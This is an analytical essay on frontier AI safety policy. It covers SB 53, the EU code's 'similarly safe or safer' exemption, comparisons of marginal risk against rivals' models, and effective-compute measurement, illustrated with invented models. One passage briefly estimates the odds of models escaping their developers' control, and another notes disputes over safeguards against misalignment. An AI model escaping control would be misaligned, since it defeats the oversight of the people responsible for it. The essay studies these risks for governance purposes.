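OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on May 28, serves as both its California framework and its public summary for the EU code. It says OpenAI will revise a model's report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". That might happen because further post-training has materially changed what the model can do, a new use or integration has materially increased the risk, or there has been a serious incident. The framework introduces these conditions as applying to models subject to the EU AI Act, but a Californian reader looking for OpenAI's test of "substantially modified" has to rely on them, and "materially"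 is no more exact than "substantially".

Every six months OpenAI will also decide whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary in three cases:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU code

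The first is an ordinary capability-delta exemption. The second exempts a model whose successor will soon have its own report. That saves writing two reports, but the older model may stay in use after the new one arrives, and the new release can be delayed. In 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

The governance framework is stricter than the Preparedness Framework in one respect, because every model it covers goes through scalable evaluations before release, whether or not the model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. Between full assessments, however, OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for example when it releases an updated model.

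### How a company's own margin gets legal force

Before SB 53, a developer that broke its own policy risked embarrassment. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that a large developer can now be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its published framework, although what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

Suppose the invented company's published rule requires a full assessment of any new model that scores at least 5 points above the last one assessed. Cedar scores 7 points above Alder, and the company releases it untested. Californian officials would have a simple case, since they would need only the two scores and the published rule. If the company had set the margin at 10 points, the release would have been lawful under its framework. If it had written "significantly more capable", officials would first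 have to persuade a court that 7 points is significant. The law holds a company to whichever margin it picked, and a company that picks an exact margin takes more legal risk than one that uses vague wording.

Anthropic's three-day testing overrun, which it disclosed in its first-year review, would arguably have been a violation under a law like SB 53. A company that had promised only to test "routinely" could have waited months longer without clearly breaking its promise. Penalizing broken promises therefore gives companies' lawyers a reason to remove numerical deadlines from their policies.

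Stelling and colleagues did not measure that effect, but they found that developers' frameworks are already vague. They scored those of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. The researchers accept that this flexibility may be sensible while the science is unsettled, but conclude that the wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

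Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts accused OpenAI in February of skipping required safeguards against misalignment when GPT-5.3-Codex became its first model to reach High in cybersecurity. OpenAI answered that its framework required them only when such ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the capacity to work independently for extended periods, which it said the model had not shown. In the 2025 framework, that phrase appears in the table column that describes the risk. The next column lists the safeguards, and it requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use without repeating the condition. Both readings are possible, but the critics' is the more natural reading of the safeguards column.

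That dispute was about the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI designates the other document as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI writes that the two "together describe" its practices, and that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. So the four examples of covered deployments and the footnote on distilled models may not be enforceable in California, which would leave OpenAI legally bound only by the vaguer commitments in the other document.

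A developer can also change its margin, but SB 53 requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The developer does not need the state's permission. The disclosure requirement matters because Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

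## What do EU rules waive for a "similarly safe or safer" model?

When a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, a company that has signed the EU code need not bring in outside evaluators before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards, send the AI Office an updated report every six months, or publish a summary of that report. It must still assess the model itself before putting it on the market.

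### The code's legal standing

The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, this currently means models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. CSET says the Act requires these companies to assess and reduce such risks but doesn't make clear how. The code's Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, gives the details.

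The European Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they showed compliance in other ways. However, following the chapter does not count as conclusive evidence of compliance.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can demand information or recall a model from August 2, 2026, and companies have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance.

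As training runs grow, more models cross the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations while remaining much less capable than the best models. The exemption limits the heaviest duties to models that might add new danger.

### Which models can serve as the reference

Appendix 2 of the chapter calls the reference model a "safe reference model". A model qualifies if it was on the market before the chapter was published on July 10, 2025, or if the company has taken it through the full process, found its risks acceptable and delivered its Model Report to the AI Office. The Model Report sets out a signatory's assessment and its reasons for going ahead. The Office must have received the report but does not have to approve it.

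The cut-off date let signatories use models already on the market as references. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces a statement in which the chairs who drafted the chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro among the most advanced models then on the EU market. All three meet the condition on dates, although nobody had assessed them under the code. A company could therefore use one of them as a reference for two years before that model had to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had tested the models under their own policies, but the appendix does not require evidence of that.

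This concession matters less with each new generation of models, because new flagships score far above anything from mid-2025. It still helps a company that releases a small, cheap model about as capable as the best models of that period.

The company must also know the reference model well, including its architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safeguards. The appendix presumes this knowledge if the company built the model. For anyone else's model, the company would need everything a full assessment requires, including the parameters, so a rival's model will rarely qualify.

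There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. For models that predate the chapter, this is the only condition about their safety. METR's sample policy has a narrower version, which requires the developer to have no reason for concern "based on post-deployment monitoring or incident reports". The code's wording would also cover a danger that a better test exposed before anyone had exploited it.

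The order of release matters because the AI Office must have the reference model's report. A company that launches a large model and two smaller versions on the same day can use the large one as the reference if the AI Office has its report. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with o3, which it released two days after GPT-4.1. That comparison would not have met this requirement unless OpenAI had submitted the o3 report early.

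### The tests for the new model

A company decides whether a model is "similarly safe or safer" separately for each risk it has identified, including the four that every signatory must cover. A model can therefore qualify for weapons but not for cyberattacks.

The company starts by identifying the new model's risks, as it would for any other model. It then asks whether it can reasonably foresee a "materially different" scenario, meaning a new way the model might lead to harm. In one scenario from METR's sample policy, a person with basic knowledge of biology develops a dangerous pathogen with a model's step-by-step guidance on genetic modification, equipment and cultivation. If the new model could also watch the person's work through a camera and correct mistakes, the company would have to consider whether that scenario was materially different. A company therefore has to analyze threats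 before it can claim the exemption.

The new model must also score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on every relevant "light-weight" benchmark. A lower score on one benchmark can't offset a higher score on another. The benchmarks must be at least state of the art, which should rule out old tests that both models pass almost perfectly. They must also meet the chapter's standards for model evaluations, including skilled elicitation. Routine "lighter-touch" evaluations don't have to meet those standards, so a company can reuse their results only if it ran the tests to the higher standard.

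Minor increases in capability are allowed only if they do not materially raise the risk. A large gain disqualifies a model even if the company believes the gain is harmless, and so does a small gain that takes the model past an important threshold. Samwald and colleagues do not define "minor", "negligible" or "material".

The last test requires that the models have no known difference in design, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to raise the risk materially, and that there be no other reasonable grounds to believe that it has risen. A new model that matches the reference model on every benchmark would still fail if it had weaker filters against misuse. A difference that nobody has noticed does not disqualify the model, because the test covers only known differences.

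When the company judges the scores and the known differences, it must also include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, such as measurement error. Unlike the margin of an exemption rule, this one makes the test harder to pass. Suppose a model scores 1 point above the reference, and the measured difference could be off by 2 points either way. The true gain could be as much as 3 points, so the company should ask whether a gain that large would still be minor and harmless. If it can't tell, it can run more tasks to reduce the error, or give up the claim.

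### One model taken through the criteria

Suppose the invented company has signed the code. In January it took Alder through the full process, and the AI Office received the report, so Alder qualifies as a safe reference model. In April the company finishes Birch, a model trained from scratch.

The company's 100 tasks are half biology and half computer security. Alder solved 60, of which 32 were in biology and 28 in security. Birch solved 63, with 32 in biology and 31 in security, so the whole gain was in security. The old test also didn't cover chemistry, autonomy or persuasion, so the company adds benchmarks for these and runs both models on them. The two tie on chemistry and autonomy, and Birch does slightly worse on persuasion. Birch's one new ability is producing realistic photographs.

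For weapons, the company finds no new scenario, the scores are tied across repeated runs, and the safeguards are the same. Photographs add nothing that would help someone make a weapon. Birch is "similarly safe" for this risk, and the company reaches the same conclusion about loss of control.

Birch completes three more of the 50 cyberattack tasks than Alder, so the company needs the allowance for minor increases. Its own security staff test both models on a simulated office network, and Birch gets no further than Alder. That is decent evidence that the three extra tasks make no material difference. But another evaluator might see them as the first sign of a new skill, and the company makes its decision without consulting one.

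Birch scores lower than Alder on manipulation but still does not qualify as similarly safe or safer, because someone could use it to fake photographs of an event during an election. This was not possible with Alder, and the persuasion benchmark does not measure it. The company therefore has to bring in outside evaluators for manipulation. It can do without them for the other three risks if its reasoning about the security score holds up.

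### What the company can skip

The status does not work in quite the same way for each duty, and the difference matters for a model like Birch.

| Duty | When the company can skip it | What the company must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Bring in outside evaluators before release | For each risk on which the model is similarly safe or safer | Run its own evaluations, and explain in the Model Report why it used no outsiders |
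| Give outside evaluators free access after release | For each risk on which the model is similarly safe or safer | Monitor how people use the model and what goes wrong |
| Update the Model Report every six months | Only if the model is similarly safe or safer on every risk the company has identified | Update the report if the case for accepting the risks no longer holds |
| Publish a summary of the Model Report | If the model is similarly safe or safer (the text does not specify on how many risks) | Send the full report to the AI Office |
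| Publish a summary of its safety framework | Only if all of its models are similarly safe or safer | Give the AI Office the full framework |

Birch therefore still needs six-monthly updates if it is among the company's most capable models, because it failed on manipulation. It is less clear whether Birch is exempt from the published summary. Read literally, the exemption might apply to a model that is "similarly safe" on only one risk. But Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks, and that favours requiring a model to be "similarly safe" on every risk. Even without an exemption, signatories have to publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce those risks.

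The access after release gives independent researchers the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning where available. Without it, they have to test the same product as any customer, with the refusals switched on.

The company must still do its own assessment before release, although it need not duplicate parts of "the model's previous systemic risk assessments" that are still appropriate. Read literally, those words refer to assessments of the same model, and Birch is new, so it has none. But in the chapter's opening principles, Samwald and colleagues write more broadly that signatories need not duplicate assessments "still appropriate to the systemic risks stemming from the model". On that reading, the company could reuse January's account of who might want a biological weapon and which steps they would find hard. Reusing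 January's test results would be harder to justify, since Birch did not take those tests.

The exemption saves the company less staff time than one might expect. It frees outside evaluators for other models, but the company's own teams save time mainly by reusing old work. It also removes the outside check on the company's own comparison of the two models. This is a reasonable trade if the new model is clearly weaker than the reference. If the two are close, an outsider might be most useful in deciding whether they really are similar, but the code does not require one at that point.

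The Model Report, which goes to the AI Office, must explain how the reference model and the new model each meet the criteria. But the Office may not have that explanation on the day of release. If the Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, with a shorter interim report in the meantime. The interim report must justify accepting the risks, but its required contents don't include the explanation of the "similarly safe" status.

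Outsiders may never learn that a company has claimed the status, because the company sends its explanation to the Office and the status can remove the duty to publish a summary. A lack of public claims therefore would not show that nobody uses the exemption. OpenAI's governance framework lists the status among its reasons for not updating a report, but this shows only that the company has planned for the exemption. California's law, by contrast, requires developers to publish a transparency report on any new frontier model, however modest the improvement.

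### When the reference model loses its status

If the reference model no longer qualifies, the company has six months to find another reference or to treat the new model like any other, which includes completing the parts of the process it skipped.

Suppose that in September better elicitation shows that Alder's true score is 68, just below the danger line at 70, and the company concludes that it can no longer call Alder's risks acceptable. It then has until March to deal with Birch. The easiest replacement for Alder is Cedar, the stronger model the company fully assessed in July. Birch scores lower than Cedar, so it will probably pass the benchmark test if Cedar's results hold up under the better elicitation. But the company may have accepted Cedar's risks only because it had added stronger safeguards. If Birch lacks them, Cedar may not qualify, and in that case the company would need to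 hire evaluators.

The company has six months to find a new basis for the exemption, which is a long time to keep selling a model whose safety case no longer has one. Other parts of the chapter can require faster action. A serious incident or near miss involving a "similar model" can be grounds for updating the report on the new one, and Samwald and colleagues expressly count reference models as similar. If the company finds that a risk has become unacceptable, it must reduce that risk to an acceptable level, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model, even during the six months.

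### From "safely derived" to "similarly safe"

The third draft of the code, from March 2025, used the term "safely derived models" for what the final version calls "similarly safe or safer models". According to the European Commission, that draft had 16 commitments on safety and security, compared with ten in the final chapter. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the draft, Hugging Face welcomed the exemption because it avoided duplicated effort.

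METR included the idea in a sample policy based on the third draft. A developer may skip some or all of the policy's processes for a new model if it made the model through "minor modifications" to one it has already assessed, and if the reasons for accepting the original model's risks "clearly apply" to the new one.

That version depends on whether one model is derived from another, as OpenAI's footnote on distilled and fine-tuned models does, while the final code depends on how the two models compare. A model trained from scratch can now qualify, as Birch does on some risks, and a model derived from a safe one has to pass the same tests as any other. This is an improvement, because a company can make a model much more dangerous than its parent by training it further. The comparison also requires the company to consider each risk in turn, which the word "clearly" did not.

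METR revised its sample after the final chapter came out, and the criteria now closely follow Appendix 2. However, the section on what the developer may skip allows "lighter-touch evaluations" to confirm that the model stays within established bounds, which is not among the code's waivers. METR cautions that its sample may not fully adhere to the code. A company that copied the provision on lighter-touch evaluations into its own framework would have to find support for it elsewhere, perhaps in the principle that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk.

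### When an update counts as the same model

All of this applies to a new model, and the Commission explained what counts as new in guidelines it published in the same month as the code. Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run. Anything the same company does to the model after that, before or after release, is further development of that model and does not make it a new one.

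Suppose the company had made Birch by giving Alder another three months of post-training. Birch would then be a later version of Alder, even under a different name. The company would need a new assessment only if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the change had materially undermined its case for accepting Alder's risks. The new ability to produce photographs probably would have undermined that case for manipulation, in which case the company would have to complete the full process before release.

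The three extra security tasks probably would not have done so on their own. The company could then release the update without comparing the two versions benchmark by benchmark or explaining to the AI Office why they were similar. So a small gain can involve less work if it comes from post-training rather than a new pre-training run, even if the two models are equally capable. This makes some sense, because the company already knows a good deal about a model it has only modified. But the risk to the public depends on what the model can do, and users could not tell how the company had made it.

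The exemption may still be useful when an update requires the full process. For comparisons between models, the chapter's glossary defines a "model" as a single version, so a company can apparently compare an updated version with an earlier one. If Birch were an update to Alder, the company could claim the status for weapons and loss of control, and bring in outside evaluators only for the risks the update changed.

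The rule for updates also depends on the company noticing that a change is material. For its most capable models, a report every six months limits how long a mistake can last. The company can skip that report if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances "have not changed" since the last one. That condition omits the word "materially", so an update that doesn't require a new assessment can still require a report.

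## Can a developer rely on the capabilities of its rivals' models?

A developer can use a rival's model to argue that the harm is already possible, but not that its own model is safe, because the rival's model comes with no finding that its risks were acceptable.

A model's marginal risk is the danger it adds to some baseline, and its absolute risk is the total danger. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines safety policies that use competitors' models as the baseline. By October 2025 thirteen organisations had published safety policies, and at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to comparison with competitors. Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, because catastrophes are so rare that nobody can estimate absolute risk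 well, but they object to using competitors as the baseline.

### The argument, premise by premise

Suppose the invented company finishes a model called Dogwood, which scores 72 on its 100 tasks, just past the danger line at 70. A rival already sells Larch, which also scores 72. The company wants to release Dogwood without the safeguards it would normally need, and argues as follows:

1. Larch has every dangerous ability that Dogwood has.
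2. People who want to do harm can already get that help from Larch.
3. Having Dogwood as well would give them nothing more.
4. So releasing Dogwood adds little to the total risk.

The company may misjudge Larch's abilities. The rival's published scores may be exaggerated or come from different tests. Developers struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025, it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Overrating Larch is the dangerous mistake, because Dogwood could then be exempted from full assessment even though it is more capable than Larch.

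The third premise is harder to satisfy than it looks, because each model solves 72 tasks but not necessarily the same 72. An attacker with both models can solve only 72 tasks if the two sets are identical, but all 100 if they overlap as little as possible, on 44 tasks. Williams and colleagues think two models would probably have some complementary strengths. They also question whether attackers would know that Larch can help them, and whether those already using the company's products would bother to switch.

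Even if all this holds, the argument works only for harms in which an attacker chooses a model. Bad medical advice, for example, does more damage as more people use models that give it. The risk of losing control of a model also grows with the number of models. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. With ten such models it is about 9.6%, although each model adds at most one percentage point.

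### A guarded rival and an untested one

The company measured both models' ability without their safeguards. But suppose the rival has trained the version of Larch it sells to refuse questions about weapons, filters its answers and closes the accounts of people who keep asking. An attacker can then get little from Larch, while Dogwood, released without safeguards, would answer freely. The second premise is then false even though the scores are equal.

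The developer therefore has to compare what an attacker can actually get from each model. Larch's safeguards count for less if people can easily trick it into answering, but the developer would have to show that they can. Some safeguards, such as account monitoring, are hard to see from outside, and Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably judge how well even their own safeguards work. The argument for an exemption is stronger if anyone can download Larch's weights (its parameters), because attackers can then train the refusals away and the rival cannot withdraw the model.

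Suppose the rival published Larch's weights without testing the model for dangerous abilities. Dogwood may still add little risk, but neither company knows how much risk Larch already posed. The 100 tasks don't cover chemistry, so both models might be able to help with chemical weapons without anyone having noticed.

This case shows why the argument is a poor reason to skip an assessment. Even if a safeguard is less useful when the harm is already possible, knowing about the harm is just as useful. A full assessment of Dogwood would also reveal something about Larch, which could help governments and other developers prepare. If the company skips it, a third developer can point to Dogwood to justify skipping its own, and three dangerous models could reach the public without anyone having assessed any of them.

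### What company policies allow

The clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies concern safeguards and decisions to proceed, and do not excuse a developer from testing.

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting the authorities. From October 2024 the policy let the company lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

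Version 3.4 of the policy instead regulates the use of the argument. Marginal risk analysis, as Anthropic defines it there, means arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic decides that the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on such an analysis to go ahead, its Risk Report must also cover:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
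- how the comparison affected its risk assessment
- what benefits there are in keeping its models in use or advancing further
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the analysis plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, which they ordinarily receive only after it has been approved. This puts the argument before people who don't run the company day to day, although Anthropic itself decides whether the role was major. Because the approval is of the Risk Report, it is unclear whether the board would have to vote before Anthropic released a model between reports.

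Comparisons with rivals can also raise Anthropic's standards. Anthropic commits to match or exceed its competitors' protection, and to delay its own models until it does, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Because this requires evidence about every such competitor, one secretive company could prevent the commitment from applying.

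OpenAI's 2025 framework normally prohibits the company from deploying a model that reaches its High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, but it can adjust the required safeguards if a rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to "rigorously confirm" that the situation has changed before making an adjustment. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism.

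The last condition prevents two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other. If OpenAI has to stay above its rival, the rival can't cite OpenAI as the weaker of the two. But the condition doesn't stop OpenAI from settling just above the least careful developer, or from moving down again if a still less careful one appeared. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone.

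Meta's 2025 framework built the comparison into its threshold by defining a model as "critical" only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that neither Dogwood nor Larch would be critical if each could help someone cause the same catastrophe. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the definition.

### OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss

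In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of language models whose weights anyone can download. Because it could not withdraw the models or filter their answers after release, it tested how capable an attacker could make them by fine-tuning the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach OpenAI's High capability threshold.

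OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, because on most of OpenAI's tests at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The existing models had not been fine-tuned in this way, so the comparison probably understated what an attacker could do with them.

OpenAI's use of the argument is much better than the one in the Dogwood example. OpenAI ran the tests first, compared gpt-oss with models that anyone could already download, and separately found that gpt-oss was below OpenAI's own threshold. However, a model that is "close" to existing ones can still be slightly more capable, and a later developer could compare its model with gpt-oss and add another small increase.

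### What the law lets a developer compare

The EU's AI Act uses the capabilities of rivals' models to decide which models pose systemic risk. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51 presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it does not pose systemic risk.

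One such argument is that the model is much less capable than the best models available. The developer must support this with evidence, and the Commission can reject it. If the Commission accepts it, the developer is exempt from all the systemic-risk duties, including assessing the model. This exemption is much broader than the one for a "similarly safe or safer" model, under which the developer must still do its own assessment. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as how many people use it.

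The EU code's exemption has a narrower effect. It frees a model from security duties if the model is "inferior" to one that anyone can download. Samwald and colleagues don't specify whether the model must be inferior in every respect. Suppose Dogwood were weaker than an open model at coding and most other tasks but better at biology. A thief interested in weapons would have good reason to steal it, so the sensible reading is that Dogwood doesn't qualify for the exemption.

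Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether EU rules also allow a signatory to compare its model with a competitor's when deciding on safeguards other than security.

California considered a stricter test in SB 1047, a bill the governor later vetoed. The bill's April 2024 text, the California Senate's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), offered a "limited duty exemption" to a model with "lower performance on all benchmarks" than a qualifying reference model and no "greater general capability". The reference could be a smaller model that "manifestly lacks" hazardous capabilities, or another model that already had the exemption, apparently including a rival's. The developer would have had to certify the basis for its claim under penalty of perjury.

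A chain of such exemptions could not lead to more capable models, because each model had to score below the one before it. However, the test used common benchmarks of general performance, so it could miss an unusual strength in virology. The developer also had to make the comparison before training, when it had only a forecast of the scores.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the committee's June amendments removed the exemption because it made little sense to fully exempt some models from a bill that treated all models above a certain size as inherently risky. The online commentary *Thoughts on SB 1047* criticized the change as making the bill more costly without improving safety.

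### How the benchmark moves

A test that compares a model with the best one available becomes more permissive every time someone releases a better model. Suppose the invented company exempts any model that scores no higher than the best open model, and the best open score rises from 56 in January to 64 in September and 72 the following May. The company can then exempt a model that scores 72 without changing its rule, even though the danger line is still at 70.

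Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models trail the most advanced models by about four months. If that lag held for dangerous abilities, a model at the frontier in January would qualify for the exemption by May, because an open model would have caught up with it. The lag may be longer or shorter in a particular field such as biology.

At the growth rates Anthropic estimated for computation and algorithms, four months of progress increases effective compute about 2.3x, well short of the 4x that called for a comprehensive assessment under its old policy. But that policy measured gains from a fixed reference, so they added up and would eventually have required an assessment. Under the open-model test, a developer that always stayed just behind the best open model would never have to do one, however fast its models improved.

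The AI Act's definition also shifts as the most advanced models improve. A model that matches today's best models may fall well short of the best models in two years while remaining just as able to help an attacker.

One remedy is to compare each model with the AI available at a fixed past date. One of Anthropic's weapons thresholds depends on whether a model would let a well-resourced team do what would otherwise require recruiting a rare specialist. A footnote in version 3.4 explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Against that baseline, Anthropic's model could still meet the threshold even if a rival's 2026 model offered the same help.

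SB 1047 originally used a similar baseline. A capability counted as hazardous if it enabled harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", and "covered" models included rivals' large models as well as the developer's own. The Assembly committee replaced this with an exclusion for harms caused by information that is "otherwise publicly accessible". The committee acknowledged that the new wording did not address online information that came from another advanced AI. If someone posted one model's answers on a website, the exclusion could then apply to harms caused by a later model giving the same answers.

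### The case against restricting only yourself

Defenders of marginal risk clauses reply that a developer cannot make the world safe alone. If attackers can choose among equally capable models, they will choose the one with the weakest safeguards, so stronger safeguards elsewhere change little. Google DeepMind wrote in its September 2025 framework that some measures protect society only if all the relevant organisations adopt them. Anthropic goes further, justifying its 2026 rewrite by arguing that if one company pauses, the least careful ones set the pace. It adds that careful developers would then lose their ability to do safety research, but concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

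The argument is reasonable when the restriction is a long pause, which could make a developer lose its place at the frontier. It is weaker for a month of tests or a filter on questions about pathogens, which are much smaller burdens. A safeguard can also be worth having even if rivals will eventually make it pointless. If open models are four months behind, restricting a frontier model's biological abilities could delay attackers by about four months, giving others time to prepare. The developer with the most capable model has no equally capable rival to cite, so it cannot use the argument to justify releasing that model.

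A court might reject a developer's argument that rivals' models would have caused the same harm anyway. Williams and colleagues compare AI developers with the owners of five asbestos mines who all failed to protect the same worker, where exposure at any two mines would have been enough to cause the disease. Each owner could claim that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. An AI developer that recognised a risk, installed safeguards and then weakened them because a competitor had none would also find it hard to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable.

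## How is a capability difference measured, and what can the comparison miss?

These exemptions all depend on measuring how much two models differ in capability. Developers either estimate how much extra training computation would have produced the new model's improvement or compare the two models' scores on the same tests. With either method, the error can be as large as the margin a rule allows, and a model can become more dangerous without any change in the measurement.

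### Effective compute

Take a reference model that a developer trained with computation *C*, and a new model that scores *p* on the relevant tests. The developer estimates *C′*, the computation with which the reference model's own training method would have produced the score *p*. The new model's lead in effective compute is then

*K* = *C′* / *C*

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a comprehensive assessment was due when *K* reached 4.

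The invented company can work this out for its own models. It trains several smaller versions of Alder and finds that each doubling of computation adds 3 points on its 100 tasks. If that trend continues above Alder's size, a model that scores *s* has *K* = 2^((*s* − 60)/3). Birch, at 63, is one doubling, or 2x, ahead. Cedar, at 67, is about 5x ahead and needs a full assessment. But if each doubling above Alder's size adds 4 points, Cedar is 3.4x ahead and is exempt. The company cannot easily find out which slope is right, because it would have to train a model several times larger than Alder with methods it has already replaced.

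Estimates for real models vary just as much. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. OpenAI's o1 comes out at 2.28 and o3 at 2.51. To turn that gap into computation, one needs *k*, the amount by which capability rises with the natural logarithm of training computation, and then *K* = e^(gap/*k*). Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models and got 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. With those values, o3's lead over o1 is 3.6x, 3.2x or 6.8x. Two of the estimates put o3 below a 4x trigger and the third puts it far above. (Anthropic's definition covered only pretrained models, so it would have left out much of o3's gain anyway.)

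In a footnote to the 2025 policy, Anthropic called the measurement "an open research question" and said it might replace effective compute with a similar metric. It planned to track a weighted mix of datasets relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science. The result can depend on the weights. If a new model is 8x ahead in biology and 2x ahead in coding, its average lead is 4x when both count equally on a logarithmic scale. If coding has three-quarters of the weight, the average falls to 2.8x, although the model is still 8x ahead in biology.

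An improvement in training methods can also be worth more for large models than for small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM network. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The models tested were very small, with at most 29 million parameters, so a developer that measures a new method at this size could badly misjudge its value in a full-size model.

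Gundlach and colleagues also found that gains overlap. A set of improvements whose separate gains multiply to 21.7x gave only 7.9x together. A developer that estimates a new model's lead by multiplying the gains from each improvement will therefore tend to overstate it, which is safer than understating it but leads to more assessments than the rule intended.

A lead in general ability can also be a poor guide to ability in one dangerous field. Claude Opus 4 scores 2.26 on the scale of Ho and colleagues and its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scores 2.22, a lead of between 1.2x and 1.4x. The comparison probably understates Opus 4's lead, because Sonnet was allowed four times as much reasoning before it answered. Still, Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a weapons threshold. A developer that relied on a general index alone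 might have exempted Opus 4 from full assessment.

### What post-training is worth

Anthropic's compute trigger left out post-training, although *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) had already tried to express post-training gains in terms of training compute. If a model with a web browser answers questions as well as a model trained with 5 times the compute but no browser, the browser's "compute-equivalent gain" is 5.

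The study used published results, not new experiments, to find cases in which a small model with some technique beat a larger model without it. If the larger model had used 20 times the computation, the technique was worth more than a 20-fold increase in computation on that test.

| Technique | How it works | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | The model reasons in writing before it answers | More than 9x on many benchmarks |
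| Few-shot prompting | The prompt includes a few solved examples | More than 26x on one language benchmark, less on others |
| Toolformer | Fine-tuning teaches the model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20x on facts, mathematics and questions about dates |
| Verification | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26x on a mathematics benchmark |
| Learning from a larger model | Fine-tuning on a stronger model's detailed explanations | About 10x on a range of tests |
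| Instruction training | Fine-tuning on human examples and preferences | More than 3,900x at following instructions, nothing on many language benchmarks |

The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training run, and better prompting needed no training at all.

Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure. A very high figure can mean that the technique is powerful, or that more training hardly helps on that test. One of their methods implied a gain of 1,200,000x on a set of mathematics problems, and they described some of its results as implausibly high. The chain-of-thought figure was too high because the larger model in the comparison was undertrained for its size, and data from other models gave much lower estimates. They could not measure the gain from most agent software, because a bare model cannot browse the web or run code no matter how long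 it is trained.

Even with those discounts, the study shows a weakness in a rule that counts only pretraining, because a developer could make an existing model much better at reasoning tasks while *K* stayed at 1. These gains are usually narrower than those from more training, though. A calculator helps with arithmetic, whereas a larger training run tends to improve almost everything, so a 9x gain from a prompt is a smaller change than a 9x gain from more computation.

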